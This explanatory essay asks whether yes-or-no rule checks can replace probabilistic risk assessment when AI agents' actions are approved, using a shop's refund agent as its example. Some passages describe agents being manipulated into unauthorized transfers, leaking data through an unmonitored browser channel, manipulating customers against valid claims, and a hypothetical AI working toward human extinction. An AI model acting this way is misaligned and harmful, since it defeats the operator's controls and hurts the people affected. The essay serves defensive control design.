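# Can a check for rule violations replace probabilistic risk assessment when automated actions are approved?

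## Two grounds for letting an automated action go ahead

A software agent is a program that takes a task and chooses its own steps towards it, calling other programs as it goes. Most of those steps are harmless, such as looking up a delivery date. Others pay out money, close an account or delete a database, and these need approval before they happen. An agent can propose thousands of actions a day, far more than a person could review, so companies use an automatic control to approve or block them.

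There are two main ways to decide whether an automated action should go ahead. A Boolean check tests the action against a list of yes-or-no conditions and allows it only if it violates none of them. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which engineers developed for spacecraft and nuclear power stations, estimates what could go wrong, how likely that is and how bad it would be. The check takes less work and gives a definite answer, while the assessment rests on estimates that people can dispute. This makes it tempting to use the check in place of the assessment.

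An online shop will serve as the example throughout. Its agent answers customers and can issue refunds, on four conditions:

1. The order exists.
2. The amount does not exceed the price the customer paid.
3. The shop has verified the customer.
4. The shop has not refunded the order already.

Commercial products already work like this. *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, uses a refund tool as its example. Only a user named John may process refunds, and only up to $500. A developer writes both conditions in Cedar, a language for access rules, and the software checks them at every call. It denies the call if no rule permits it or if any "forbid" rule matches, even when other rules permit the call.

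### The Boolean check

An independent researcher, Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, put the idea into formal terms under the name of a Right-to-Act protocol. Let a be a proposed action and C₁ to Cₙ the conditions (Lavi calls them constraints; other writers call them gates). Cᵢ(a) equals 1 if the action meets condition i and 0 if it violates it. Then:

ALLOW if and only if there is no i with Cᵢ(a) = 0.

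In every other case, the system defers, passes the decision to a person or asks for more information. Lavi calls this non-action and treats it as a proper outcome, not an error.

The rule deliberately uses no arithmetic. It is non-compensatory, meaning that good results on some conditions cannot make up for a bad result on another. A customer of ten years with a clean record still does not get a second refund for the same order. A risk score is compensatory because it adds up weighted signals and compares the sum with a threshold, and Lavi offers a short proof that such scores cannot in general replace the check. The paper concludes, "Legitimacy is not a score. It is a boundary." Lavi uses "legitimacy" to mean that a decision has earned the right to be carried out, which is separate from whether the agent had permission and whether the action looks harmful.

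Lavi's main example is an online platform whose AI system proposes to disable a user's account immediately. Automated flags recur, the behavior resembles known abuse, the model's confidence is high, and the account has a suspicious past. A weighted sum of these four signals exceeds the threshold, so a score-based system disables the account. Lavi then adds a required condition, sufficient verification of the context, and supposes that it fails, perhaps because someone hacked the user's device or other users coordinated their reports. Under the Right-to-Act rule, the system must then escalate the case or ask for information.

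The case is limited evidence because it is constructed and the check uses a fact that the score does not include. Some of the difference in outcome comes from that fact, so the difference would shrink if the score included it too. It is also unclear how a program would establish that context is "sufficient", which is much harder than finding out whether an order exists.

Lavi acknowledges leaving the content of the conditions to each domain and giving no method for choosing or calibrating them. Lavi also does not claim that every decision reduces to yes-or-no questions without expert work, and does not aim to replace safety work or statistical certification. Anyone who wants the check to replace risk assessment will have to argue for that separately.

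"The action violates no condition" and "the action meets every condition" are equivalent only if each condition has a known answer. Suppose the payments database is down, and nobody can tell whether the shop has already refunded the order. The check finds no violation, so a careless implementation issues the refund. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) describes a similar scheme for high-risk agents in which a condition can take a third value, unknown, and an unknown blocks the action just as a violation does. Engineers call this failing closed, and a sound Boolean check needs to do it.

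Any control of this sort can wrongly allow an action (a false permission) or wrongly stop one (a false refusal). Amazon's guide contains a small false refusal. The stated requirement is refunds of $500 or less, but the rule as written permits only amounts below $500, so John cannot refund exactly $500.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, used to ask what can go wrong at a plant and what the consequences would be. According to the NRC's *Risk Assessment in Regulation*, it now also asks how likely the accident is. Those three questions define probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The EU's AI Act similarly defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

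The classic statement comes from two engineering consultants, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They describe a risk analysis as a table. Each row holds a scenario sᵢ, its probability pᵢ and its consequence xᵢ, and the whole set of rows is the risk. From such a table one can work out the expected loss, which multiplies each scenario's probability by its harm and adds up the results:

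Expected loss = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ.

Kaplan and Garrick distinguished that single number from the risk itself. A 1% chance of losing $100 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million both have an expected loss of $1, but few people would call them the same risk. They preferred a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. The expected loss is enough to judge a $120 refund, but it might not be enough for an action that could bankrupt the shop.

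The probabilities need not be precise. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) have assessors of advanced AI systems place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because records of past failures are scarce or nonexistent.

For example, a customer writes that a pair of headphones arrived broken and asks for a $120 refund. The order exists, the customer paid $120, the login is valid, and the ledger contains no earlier refund. All four conditions are met, so the check allows the payment.

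For the risk assessment, suppose the shop's records support these figures, which are invented for the example, and suppose that no two of the scenarios happen together:

| What can go wrong | Probability | Loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The headphones work and the claim is false | 0.030 | $120 | $3.60 |
| A thief controls the account | 0.002 | $300 | $0.60 |
| An earlier refund has not reached the ledger yet | 0.005 | $120 | $0.60 |

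(The thief costs more because the shop pays twice, once to the thief and once to the real customer, and spends $60 of staff time sorting it out.)

Paying has an expected loss of $4.80, which the shop must compare with the expected loss from refusing. Suppose that turning away an honest customer costs the shop $25 in complaints and lost business. Since the claim is honest with probability 0.963, refusing has an expected loss of about $24, so the shop should pay.

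Both methods allow the refund, but on different grounds. The check allows it because it finds none of the listed violations, and the assessment allows it because the expected loss is lower from paying than from refusing. The two methods can disagree if this is the customer's fifth broken pair this month. The refund still passes the check, because none of the four conditions mentions past claims. But if the probability of a false claim is now 0.40, the expected loss from paying rises to $49.20 and the expected loss from refusing falls to about $15, so the assessment favors refusing.

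In the table's last two rows, the check treated the login and the ledger as correct, while the assessment included a small expected loss for the chance that either was wrong.

### Accurate on average, and wrong for this customer

People easily confuse a third standard, predictive accuracy, with expected loss. Under this standard, a model trained on past refunds would be allowed to decide claims based on how well it predicts which ones are false.

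One trouble is that accuracy counts mistakes without weighing them. If 3% of claims are false, a model that labels every claim honest is right 97% of the time and catches nobody. Legal theorists have worked through the same problem for trials. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, a survey of attempts to treat legal proof as probability, a decision against someone minimizes expected cost when

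p / (1 − p) > cost of wrongly deciding against the person / cost of wrongly deciding in the person's favor,

where p is the probability that the person is liable. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, p has to exceed 0.9. For the headphones, leaving aside the two rarer scenarios, the ratio is 25 to 120, and the shop should refuse once a false claim is more than about 17% likely. The threshold that produces the fewest mistakes overall is 50%. A model tuned for accuracy would therefore pay the customer with five broken pairs, at 40%, and lose money by it.

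A deeper problem with statistical prediction concerns the individual case. In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that simple statistical rules predict human behavior at least as well as trained clinicians do, and decades of studies support him. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) cites a review of 136 such comparisons. Mechanical rules were clearly better in 46% of them, and clinicians in fewer than 6%. Recht's explanation is that the scoring method nearly determines the result, because a rule fitted to past averages is close to the best anyone can do when predictions are scored by their average success. Such a rule is therefore the right tool for someone who cares only about the average.

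The person affected by an action may care about their own case rather than the average. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who objected in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so. Meehl's example of what a formula can miss is a professor who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. In the shop, the equivalent might be a courier's photograph of a crushed parcel. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered objections like Allport's by arguing that if every patient were truly unique, doctors could learn nothing from earlier patients either.

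Courts face a sharper form of the puzzle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a hypothetical case in which 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 of them paid. The probability that a randomly chosen spectator did not pay is just above the 50% that a civil suit requires. Yet it seems absurd that the organizers could win against any spectator they chose to sue. Some theorists call this intuition a bias, since courts trust eyewitnesses, who are often wrong. Others reply that a verdict needs evidence about the particular person, though that is hard to define when all evidence works by putting people into classes. The dispute is unsettled, and it applies to PRA as well, because the 0.40 for the fifth broken pair also comes from what other customers did. A Boolean check avoids the problem only as long as its conditions concern this order and this customer. A new condition that blocked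 anyone with five claims in a month would bring it back.

Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) point out in *Against Predictive Optimization* that a court that sets high bail because it expects a defendant to reoffend can make reoffending more likely. They also describe a Dutch algorithm for detecting welfare fraud that wrongly accused 30,000 parents. Many of those decisions rested on incorrect data and the parents had no recourse, so the case supports a right of appeal more than it counts against accurate prediction.

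### Three meanings of "stand in for"

People often mean different things when they argue about whether a check for rule violations can replace probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and the answer depends on what they mean.

Replacing risk assessment can mean giving the same verdicts. This is the easiest claim to test, because we can run both methods on the same refunds and count the disagreements. The fifth broken pair is already one disagreement. A new condition about repeated claims would remove it, but the methods would disagree again at the next pattern that nobody had listed.

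Replacing risk assessment can mean keeping total harm no higher, even if the rule check reaches different verdicts on individual actions. Two controls could disagree about hundreds of refunds and still lose the same amount over a year, or agree on all but one refund and have very different losses because that one was disastrous. The comparison has to include the harm done by refusals, or at least hold the number of refusals fixed, because otherwise a control that refuses everything would rank best.

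Replacing probabilistic risk assessment can also mean supplying the evidence a regulator needs. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a procedure for certifying AI systems in which a public authority first fixes an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it covers. The developer then passes if statistical tests put a low enough upper bound on the system's failure rate. Their model is aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion per hour. A Boolean check returns an answer about one action, so even a large number of checks does not automatically give this kind of regulator the failure rate it needs for the whole system.

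Current law requires less than Levy and Perl would like. They say that no major AI framework defines acceptable risk in numbers. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "state of the art" risk modeling from developers of the most advanced models but does not define the term. So it is partly an open question what the check would have to supply.

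### The case for each

Supporters of the Boolean check argue first that some requirements should hold whatever an action's other merits. If the shop has already refunded an order, it should not refund it again, however favorable the other factors are. Zabolotnii argues that when the attributes are safety conditions, a compensatory rule can allow an action that violates one condition because it satisfies another. The check also needs no probabilities, which in a new field may be little better than guesses. When it refuses an action, the log records which condition failed, so the customer or an auditor can dispute that finding. The check can also run outside the agent. AWS advertises its own version by saying that enforcement stays the same however a developer builds the agent, so a confused or manipulated agent's reasoning cannot override it.

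Supporters of PRA start from the harm an action could cause. An action can violate nothing on the list and still be a bad idea, and the list doesn't show how bad. PRA requires somebody to search for the scenarios that no condition covers, and it distinguishes a $6 mistake from a $6 million one. It also counts the harm of refusing, which the check treats as zero. Kaplan and Garrick answered the complaint that the probabilities are guesswork by arguing that probability is the tool for handling a lack of data, so thin data is a reason to use it. A shop that declines to estimate the chance that a claim is false must still pay or refuse it, and the right choice depends on that chance.

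## Writing the list of conditions

The shop's four conditions look sensible, but somebody came up with them without following a procedure. A Boolean check is only as safe as its list of conditions, and safety engineers have a procedure for writing such a list.

### From a loss to a condition

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a failure to control a system, whether or not any part broke. The *STPA Handbook*, which Leveson wrote with John Thomas in 2018, starts from what people want to protect and works down to what a controller must not do. Here is one refund hazard carried through the steps:

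| Step | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | An outcome that the people concerned find unacceptable | The shop loses money |
| Hazard | A state of the system that leads to a loss in the worst surroundings | The shop has paid back more on an order than the customer paid |
| Unsafe control action | A command that leads to the hazard in a particular context | The agent issues a refund when this refund plus earlier ones exceed the price |
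| Constraint | The reverse of the unsafe control action | The agent must not issue a refund if this refund plus earlier ones exceed the price |

After identifying the hazard, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what, then looks for unsafe actions. In the shop, the agent sends refund commands to a payment service, and the ledger shows what the service has paid. The analyst considers four ways in which each command could cause a hazard: the agent doesn't give it; gives it in the wrong context; gives it too early, too late or out of order; or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The last does not apply to a refund, which is instantaneous.

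The derived constraint is better than the shop's original conditions. Suppose a $120 order contains three $40 lamps, and two arrive broken a week apart. The shop refunds the first. Its original fourth condition, that it has not already refunded the order, blocks the second refund. This is a false refusal, since the refunds would total only $80. The constraint in the table allows the second refund, and it also replaces the second condition, which capped the amount at the price.

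The final step is to find out why an unsafe action might still happen. A controller acts on its internal picture of the thing it controls, which the *STPA Handbook* calls a process model, and this picture can be wrong. If an earlier refund hasn't reached the ledger, the agent's process model will show money still available to refund. The risk assessment of the headphones refund assigned a probability to this, but STPA is a worst-case method and doesn't require one. Instead, the analysis produces a new requirement, such as making the ledger record each refund before the money leaves.

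The procedure also shows that an approval check cannot catch an action the agent fails to propose. If the agent never issues a refund that the shop owes, there is nothing to check. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by adding rules that require actions as well as rules that block them. In its example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, an agent reschedules a work meeting to make room, and its email to colleagues reveals the reason. The analysis lists what each person values, turns those values into losses and ends with two enforceable rules. An email must leave out anything private to people other than its recipient, and the agent must email every attendee directly after changing an event.

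Doshi and colleagues built a formal model of such a system and searched it automatically for leaks. The search quickly found leaks in the model without the rules, but none once the rules were added. It covered only sequences of limited length in a model, so the result is stronger evidence for the logic of the rules than for how a working agent would behave.

### Putting the condition into software

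A condition written in plain English still has to be translated into a form that software can test. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes one current design, the Open Agent Passport. Each agent has a signed "passport" listing the kinds of action it may take and its limits, for example $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per day. A "policy pack" contains the rules for one kind of action. The paper's refund pack requires an amount, a currency and a reason code, and denies the refund if the amount exceeds the agent's limit, the currency is unsupported or the reason is not on an approved list.

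The software intercepts every tool call, which is a request by the agent to run another program. It checks whether the passport is active, whether it covers this kind of action, whether a policy pack exists and whether the agent's identity has been sufficiently verified. Then it tests the call against the rules. If any check fails, the software denies the call and gives the reason. Otherwise it allows the call, unless the passport requires human approval. Under the specification, such calls go to a person, but the reference software didn't yet send them to one when Uchibeke published the paper.

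*PolicyGuide* (2026) instead has a language model decide whether the policy's requirements are met, using facts that tools have confirmed and, where the policy requires it, the user's consent. Separate software blocks any call that would change data until the model authorizes it. This suits policies that exist only as prose, but if the model misreads the policy, the blocking software cannot correct the error.

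### A hazard nobody listed

Uchibeke's refund pack has no rule about earlier refunds, so if an agent requests the same $120 refund twice, with a supported currency and an approved reason, the pack allows both. The pack is only an illustration, and a real shop would presumably add more rules, but it shows the limit of failing closed. The system denies any kind of action not listed in the passport, but it allows any action of a permitted kind that the rules don't forbid.

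McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, calls this gap "ungoverned capability". In one of McCann's examples, an agent can send email, query a database and browse the web. A filter checks its emails for sensitive information, but the agent puts the information into a web address and opens that address with its browser, which the filter doesn't monitor.

STPA can help analysts find missing hazards. If an analyst thinks of an unsafe action that leads to none of the listed hazards, the list may be incomplete. Refunding headphones that work is such an action. It costs the shop money, but the hazard in the table doesn't cover it because the shop pays back no more than the customer paid. The analyst should add the hazard that the shop has refunded goods with nothing wrong with them. Somebody would then at least have had to consider the customer with five broken pairs in a month.

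The analyst still has to think of the unsafe action. The *STPA Handbook* calls its four categories provably complete, but they cover only the ways a command can go wrong, and the contexts in which this might happen are endless. Language models can now help find unsafe actions, though they can miss hazards too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) therefore applies STPA to an AI tool that performs STPA, and derives 29 principles for the tool and the system around it.

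### A condition that measures something else

Adding the hazard of a false claim gives the shop a new constraint: the agent must not refund goods that work. No program can inspect the customer's headphones, so the shop has to test something else, such as whether the customer sent a photograph of the damage. This is a proxy, and a customer can satisfy it with a picture of somebody else's broken pair. The shop's third condition is also a proxy, because it uses a valid login to identify the customer, and a thief with the password can log in too.

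The *STPA Handbook* tells analysts to describe an unsafe action by what is actually true, and to treat the controller's mistaken belief as a cause. "The agent pays a thief" is the unsafe action, while "the login looks valid" helps explain how it happens. If the shop writes only "the login looks valid" into its policy, it can easily forget that a thief's login can look valid too.

Boeing's 737 MAX is the most serious example. The plane had software called MCAS that could push the nose down. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), MCAS activated when the pilots were flying manually, the flaps were fully retracted and the measured angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, exceeded a threshold. A high reading from either of the two sensors was enough to meet the last condition.

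On October 29, 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right. Automatic nose-down commands came more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered most of them but only partly countered the last few, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, the sensors on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 differed by 59 degrees, and 157 people died.

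Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that MCAS departed from its design. It acted because the readings from one sensor met its conditions. If the design had also required the two sensors to roughly agree, that condition would not have been met on either flight.

The error was in the assumptions that made the design look acceptable. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize an unwanted nose-down command, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls and would follow procedures they knew from memory. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator. Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabilizer, the tail surface that MCAS controlled, but it did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the test pilots never faced the speed and altitude alerts and the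 shaking control column that the fault also caused. The accident crews faced these along with the nose-down commands and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

In October 2019, Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, published their final *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* on the Lion Air crash. According to GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash*, the investigators found that the MCAS software's reliance on one sensor "met all certification requirements", based on incorrect assumptions and an incomplete review of the cockpit effects. They listed nine contributing factors, and Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, notes that the software alone would not have brought the plane down.

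The case doesn't favor risk assessment over a list of conditions, because a wrong belief about how people respond can lead either method to a wrong result. Boeing had also assessed the risk. It classed unintended activation of MCAS as "major", which meant a remote probability and effects such as reduced control or extra work for the crew. It based that classification on the same assumptions about pilots.

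### A property no program can decide

Some conditions are mathematically impossible to test. Suppose the shop lets its agent write and run its own scripts, on the condition that no script ever refunds an order twice. The check would have to read any script and correctly predict what it will do.

McCann argues that no such check can exist, citing a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's behavior and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. McCann treats a program as a function that turns inputs into outputs and a record of its effects on the world. "The effects comply with the policy" is then such a property, unless every program complies or none does.

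A perfect check for double refunds is impossible because it would solve the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. For any calculation X that involves no payments, someone can write a script that runs X and then refunds order 1182 twice. The script breaks the shop's rule if and only if X finishes, so a perfect check would also determine whether X finishes, whatever X is.

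This still leaves the shop some options. A cautious check can refuse every script that it cannot prove safe, though it will also refuse some safe ones. The shop can also restrict the language the agent writes in. McCann accepts that if this language is limited enough, a program may be able to decide whether the agent complies.

McCann prefers another solution, in which the agent can calculate anything but can act only by submitting a structured request, such as "refund order 1182, $120". The check examines only the request, not the program that produced it, and comparing $120 with a price is easy. Rice's theorem is not a problem for the shop's original agent, which already works this way, but it does matter for a coding agent that asks permission to run a program it has just written.

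Uchibeke also limits the language in which the conditions are written. Rules may compare numbers and look items up in finite lists, but they may not contain loops. Every test therefore finishes, in a time proportional to the number of rules, which is typically three to eight. Some reasonable policies don't fit these limits. Uchibeke gives the example of a policy that allows a payment if the caller's manager has approved it, the receiving account is in the same jurisdiction and the amount is below a 30-day rolling average. Expressing this policy requires combining policies or extending the language.

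A program may take too long to decide a question, even if it can do so in principle. An agent with ten tools and 100 possible settings for each has 1,000 possible calls at every step, and 10³⁰ possible sequences of ten calls. Other conditions, such as Lavi's "sufficient" context, cannot be checked because nobody has defined them.

Even a perfectly enforceable policy can be a bad one. McCann gives computer-checked proofs for the proposed architecture in a companion paper, but warns that such a system will faithfully carry out a bad policy.

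### Obeying the rules and causing harm

A better set of rules might not remove the danger. Deontology is a family of moral theories that judge actions by duties and prohibitions more than by how good their consequences are. Its strict forms resemble a Boolean check because they hold that some acts are wrong whatever good they would do. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that a powerful AI could obey standard deontological rules and still endanger humanity.

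The main argument starts from a principle many deontologists accept, that the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing benefits. Creating a person causes them to experience both pain and pleasure. Under this principle, creating people is wrong unless the pleasure vastly outweighs the pain.

Suppose an AI follows this principle and expects humans to use it to create enormous future populations. If it aims to commit as few wrongs as possible over time, it might disable the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive today to avoid helping create 10²³ more. If its rules forbid that, it might persuade a few powerful people that humanity should die out, since honest persuasion violates no standard prohibition.

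Some deontologists also deny that the number of victims matters. One proposal is to toss a weighted coin to choose between saving a larger and a smaller group. D'Alessandro points out that if the choice were between human extinction and the death of half the population, the odds against extinction would be only two to one.

The best general reply is to add absolute safety rules, such as "never kill people", and let the AI follow its morality only within them. D'Alessandro responds that almost every action has some chance of causing serious harm, so a ban on any such chance would forbid nearly everything. Allowing actions below a certain probability of harm requires an arbitrary threshold. A threshold also doesn't rank the forbidden actions, so an AI forced to choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing extinction would have no reason to prefer the thousand deaths.

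This response is weaker against an approval check for a narrow agent. The shop's agent can always decline to pay and leave the case to a person, so it never has to choose between two forbidden actions. The check also has no goals, so it won't plan ways to reduce future violations. Doshi and colleagues argue that agents built for one task are easier to secure because people can say precisely what they must do. D'Alessandro also accepts that moral rules may be useful for more restricted systems.

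The part about persuasion does apply here. Suppose the shop rewards its agent for keeping refund costs low. The agent could meet every condition on every refund it issues and still talk customers out of valid claims, because no condition covers what it tells them.

### What a yes or no discards, and what it gains

Even a well-chosen condition discards information. A $500 limit gives the same result for a $5 refund as for a $499 one, and the same result for a $501 refund as for a $50,000 one. The result doesn't show how severe a mistake would be or how close the action came to the limit. It also doesn't show how uncertain a fact is, since "verified" can describe a customer who showed identification in a store or one who typed the right password from an unfamiliar country.

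The shop can recover some of this by using more than two outcomes. Doshi and colleagues let some actions proceed automatically, block others and ask the user to confirm those that are uncertain or high-stakes. The shop might pay refunds up to $100 automatically, send those up to $500 to an employee and refuse the rest. But someone then has to decide how much harm justifies each level, which is a rough form of risk assessment.

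Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops the passport software, found that the check took a median of 53 milliseconds per decision over 1,000 requests. Testing the policy took about 15 milliseconds, and most of the rest was spent looking up the passport and signing the result. The check is much faster than a human reviewer, but speed is a weak reason to prefer it to a risk score, since adding up a few weighted signals is also quick.

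The stronger argument is that decisions can be audited. The passport software signs and dates every decision, and the same inputs always produce the same answer, so an auditor can repeat the test. Customers can also challenge a decision. If the shop refuses a refund because the ledger shows an earlier one, the customer can use a bank statement to prove the ledger wrong. A shop can record and repeat a risk score too, but a customer who learns that they scored 0.71 against a threshold of 0.70 has no specific fact to dispute.

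An audit needs more than a reason code. After reviewing 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that people should be able to trace every important action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three.

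Uchibeke's company also tested a check outside the model. In a public contest, participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. In several sessions they convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent, but the check still blocked it because the amount was too high or the recipient was not on the approved list.

The contest's headline figures are less informative. Attackers succeeded in 74.6% of 788 attempts under the most permissive policy and in none of 879 under the strictest. But the strictest policy gave the agent no permitted actions and a spending limit of $0, so it would have blocked honest transfers too. Under the permissive policy, the model declined to attempt 202 of the transfers, and the check stopped only five of the 586 that reached it. The software was the same under both policies, and an attacker who persuaded the model succeeded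 whenever the policy had no condition against the transfer.

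## Comparing the check with a risk score on the same cases

Good conditions can be combined in different ways, so a risk score can use the same facts as a Boolean check and still lead to a different decision. Running both on the same actions shows whether any advantage of the check comes from the facts it uses, the way it combines them, or both.

### Can a weighted sum copy the check?

Lavi argues that it cannot. Lavi defines a compensatory scoring system as one that calculates

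S(a) = w₁x₁(a) + w₂x₂(a) + … + wₘxₘ(a)

and allows the action a when S(a) ≥ θ. Each x is a favorable signal between 0 and 1, no weight is negative, and θ is the threshold. According to the theorem, such a system is not equivalent to a Boolean check if at least one condition must hold individually.

The proof constructs an action on which the check and the risk score disagree. The action violates condition Cₖ, so the check refuses it. But its other signals are high enough for their weighted sum to reach θ even if signal k contributes nothing, so the score allows it. The two rules are therefore not equivalent.

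Suppose the shop gives each of its four refund conditions a weight of 1 and allows any refund that scores at least 3. A second refund on the same order violates one condition but meets the other three, so it scores 3 and the shop pays twice.

Lavi's theorem is true of many scores but not all, because the other signals can't always be high enough to offset a violation. If the shop raises the threshold to 4, a refund that violates one condition can score at most 3. With yes-or-no inputs, only a refund that meets all four conditions reaches 4, so the score and the check agree on every refund. A score can reproduce any check with n conditions in the same way if every weight is 1 and the threshold is n.

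According to Lavi's corollary, no choice of weights can repair a score unless someone turns it into "an explicit hard-constraint system". It's unclear whether this exception covers a score that copies the check by using weights of 1 and a threshold of n. If it does, the corollary is true but means little more than that a score behaves like the check only when someone makes it do so. If the exception covers only a separate veto outside the sum, the corollary is false, because the copy still fits Lavi's definition of a compensatory score. Lavi's proof favors the broader exception, since it requires a violated condition to act as a "hard blocker", and every violated condition in the copy does.

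*One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026), which concerns agents that must satisfy separate controls on authority, budget and evidence, made a similar mistake and corrected it. An early draft claimed that any strictly increasing score that admits at least one action will also admit some action that one control has vetoed. An independent review refuted this with three weights of 1 and a threshold of 2.5. A perfect action scores 3 and passes, while a vetoed action scores at most 2 and fails.

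Besanson replaced the claim with an exact condition. Let W be the sum of the weights and w_min the smallest weight. The score admits some vetoed action if and only if

θ ≤ W − w_min.

A vetoed action gets 0 from at least one control, so its highest possible score is W − w_min, which it reaches when the control with the smallest weight gives it 0 and all the others give it 1. A vetoed action with this score passes if the threshold is W − w_min or lower, and no vetoed action passes if the threshold is higher.

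A risk score that rejects every vetoed action can also reject actions that the check would allow. Suppose the signals can be fractions and an action scores 0.8 on each of the three controls. No control vetoes it, but its total of 2.4 is below the 2.5 threshold, so the score rejects it.

The copy is also easy to break. Suppose the shop adds a fifth condition with a weight of 1 and forgets to raise the threshold from 4 to 5. The score now allows any refund that violates only one condition, including a double refund it used to stop. Adding a condition to a Boolean check can never make it allow more refunds. This is a good practical reason to prefer the check when the shop wants any single violation to block a refund, but it is a weaker claim than Lavi's.

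### The exact condition for agreement

Zabolotnii proves when a score and a check give identical answers, counting warnings instead of favorable signals. Let mᵢ be 1 if detector i finds a problem and 0 if it doesn't. The score refuses an action once w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ reaches the threshold τ. Zabolotnii's Proposition 1 states that the score agrees with the check on every case if and only if

0 < τ ≤ the smallest weight.

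The result assumes that every weight is positive and every signal is yes or no. Both rules must use the same detectors, and the check must refuse exactly when at least one detector fires. For each detector, the cases must also include one in which only that detector fires.

A case in which nothing fires scores 0, which is below any positive threshold τ, so both rules allow it. If τ is no greater than the smallest weight, any case in which something fires scores at least τ, and both rules refuse it. Under that condition, the two rules agree on every case.

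For the other direction, suppose τ exceeds the weight of some detector j. The set includes a case in which only j fires. That case scores wⱼ, which is below τ, so the score allows an action that the check refuses. (A threshold of zero or less would fail too, because the score would refuse even clean cases.)

The assumption about detectors firing alone is necessary. If a detector with a small weight fired only alongside a heavier one, the two rules might agree on every case despite a higher threshold. They could then disagree the first time the lighter detector fired alone.

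Zabolotnii takes weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6 from a software vendor's introductory example. With three yes-or-no signals, A, B and C, there are eight possible cases:

| Signals that fire | Score | Check | Score with threshold 0.6 | Score with threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| C | 0.25 | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| B | 0.30 | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
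| A | 0.45 | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| B and C | 0.55 | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| A and C | 0.70 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| A and B | 0.75 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| A, B and C | 1.00 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

At a threshold of 0.6, the score allows four of the seven combinations that the check refuses. At 0.25, it refuses all seven, but any single signal is then enough for a refusal. The weights no longer affect the decision, and calculating the score is unnecessary because the check gives the same result. If someone raised the threshold to 0.26, signal C alone would no longer be enough for a refusal.

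The vendor's own example uses probabilities instead of yes-or-no signals, which makes a single warning even weaker. A message judged 85% likely to be asking for someone's credentials scores only 0.45 × 0.85 = 0.38, so the rule doesn't quarantine it. Another of the vendor's guides avoids this problem by setting a separate threshold for each hazard.

### Three rules on 174 constructed cases

Zabolotnii then compared the rules on changes that a coding agent might make to files. Of the 174 constructed cases, 87 have a deliberate fault and 87 are harmless controls. A safe system should block 63 of the faulty changes and send the other 24 to a human reviewer.

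The check and the score used the same three detectors: one for writes outside the permitted area, one for secrets such as passwords, and one for tampering with the project's tests. A third rule, which Zabolotnii calls protocol-only, looked at whether the agent had declared a permitted location and a well-formed change. It did not inspect the contents. These are the results from the final run:

| Outcome | Check | Score, published settings | Score, tuned in hindsight | Protocol-only |
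|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed, but should have been blocked (of 63) | 0 | 56 | 0 | 38 |
| Allowed, but needed review (of 24) | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Refused, but harmless (of 87) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The published settings stopped only seven of the 87 faulty changes. Each of the seven set off two detectors, for a score of 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. The proposition predicts this result, since no single detector had enough weight to cause a refusal.

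To tune the score, Zabolotnii tried 114 combinations, pairing each of the six possible orders of the three weights with 19 thresholds. Thirty combinations matched the check on every case, all with thresholds of 0.25 or less. Anyone who knew the proposition could have chosen one of these settings before seeing any cases, so tuning "in hindsight" gave the score less of an advantage than it might seem. The first version of the experiment had tested only the published settings, so scores in general looked worse than the check until Zabolotnii ran the wider search.

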